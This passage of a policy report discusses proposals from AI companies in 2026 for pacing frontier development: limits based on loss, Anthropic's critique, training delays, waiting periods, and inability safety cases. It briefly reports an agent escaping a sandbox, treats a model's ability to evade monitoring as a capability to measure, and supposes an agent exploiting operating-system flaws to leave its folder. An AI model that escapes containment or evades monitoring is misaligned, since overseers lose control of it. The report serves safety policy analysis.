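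Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that this shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model suggests that such openness could intensify a race. But the teams in their model cannot make agreements, and developers who make one need some way to check that everyone is keeping it.

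OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea on 30 November. Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to require evidence of adequate safeguards before each further step. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what penalty a company would face for breaking the rules.

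OpenAI argues that cautious developers will fall behind without shared rules. It says it stopped training and testing its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a sandbox. It did so "at a real competitive cost", but Constantin gives no figure. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, had already reported a pause after a sandbox escape on 18 August, so either the accounts differ on the date or there were two pauses.

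Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, Kaplan gave these scores from Anthropic's general measure of capability:

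| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily evade the limit by changing the training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the finished model. In the two-developer game, one side could then break the agreement without the other noticing. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic also pointed out that developers could use the waiting time to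 find better training methods (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would still allow. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would transfer exactly, because companies under a limit would concentrate on the kinds of progress it still allowed.

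### What a six-week delay achieves

Anthropic, acting on its own, postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls this very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it if its rivals carried on and a six-week delay in pretraining set it back by six weeks.

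The delay probably slows AI as a whole much less. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks it is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

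The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a developer is not allowed to use a new model to help build more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
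| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that the 14-day period stays in force as AI takes over more of the research, and that the longer period starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei agrees that the United States should seek coordination with China but considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. They also disagree about what to limit. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models until their safety has caught up with their capability. Lifland expects disputes over whether to block a model, because the science of assessing these risks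 is still immature. A cap would not require anyone to judge whether a particular safety case was good enough.

### Assurance that expires

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

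Shah and colleagues call this type of argument an inability safety case. Developers test whether a model could cause severe harm if it tried. If it couldn't, they don't need to show that it wouldn't try. The argument is reasonable for a weak model, and the developer gives up little performance by relying on it. But each more capable model needs a new test, and eventually one will fail it. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that the argument might soon stop applying.

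Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of software tasks a model can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. If a safety case holds only while models can't complete tasks above a certain length, and today's best model manages a quarter of that length, then at that rate the safety case would stop holding after two doublings, or just over seven months. The researchers also find that capabilities are becoming harder to measure, so a developer may not notice when a model passes the limit.

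A proof about a gate does not become outdated just because the component behind the gate becomes more capable, since the proof assumes nothing about how capable that component is. Its other assumptions can still fail. For example, a more capable agent may find a flaw in the operating system that is supposed to keep it in one folder.

A developer who relies on a model's limited capability to show that it is safe postpones much of the assurance work. Shah and colleagues recommend forecasting when models will reach a dangerous level of capability and preparing safeguards in time. A developer whose safeguards aren't ready when a model reaches that level must either hold it back while competitors release theirs, or release it without a good argument that it is safe.
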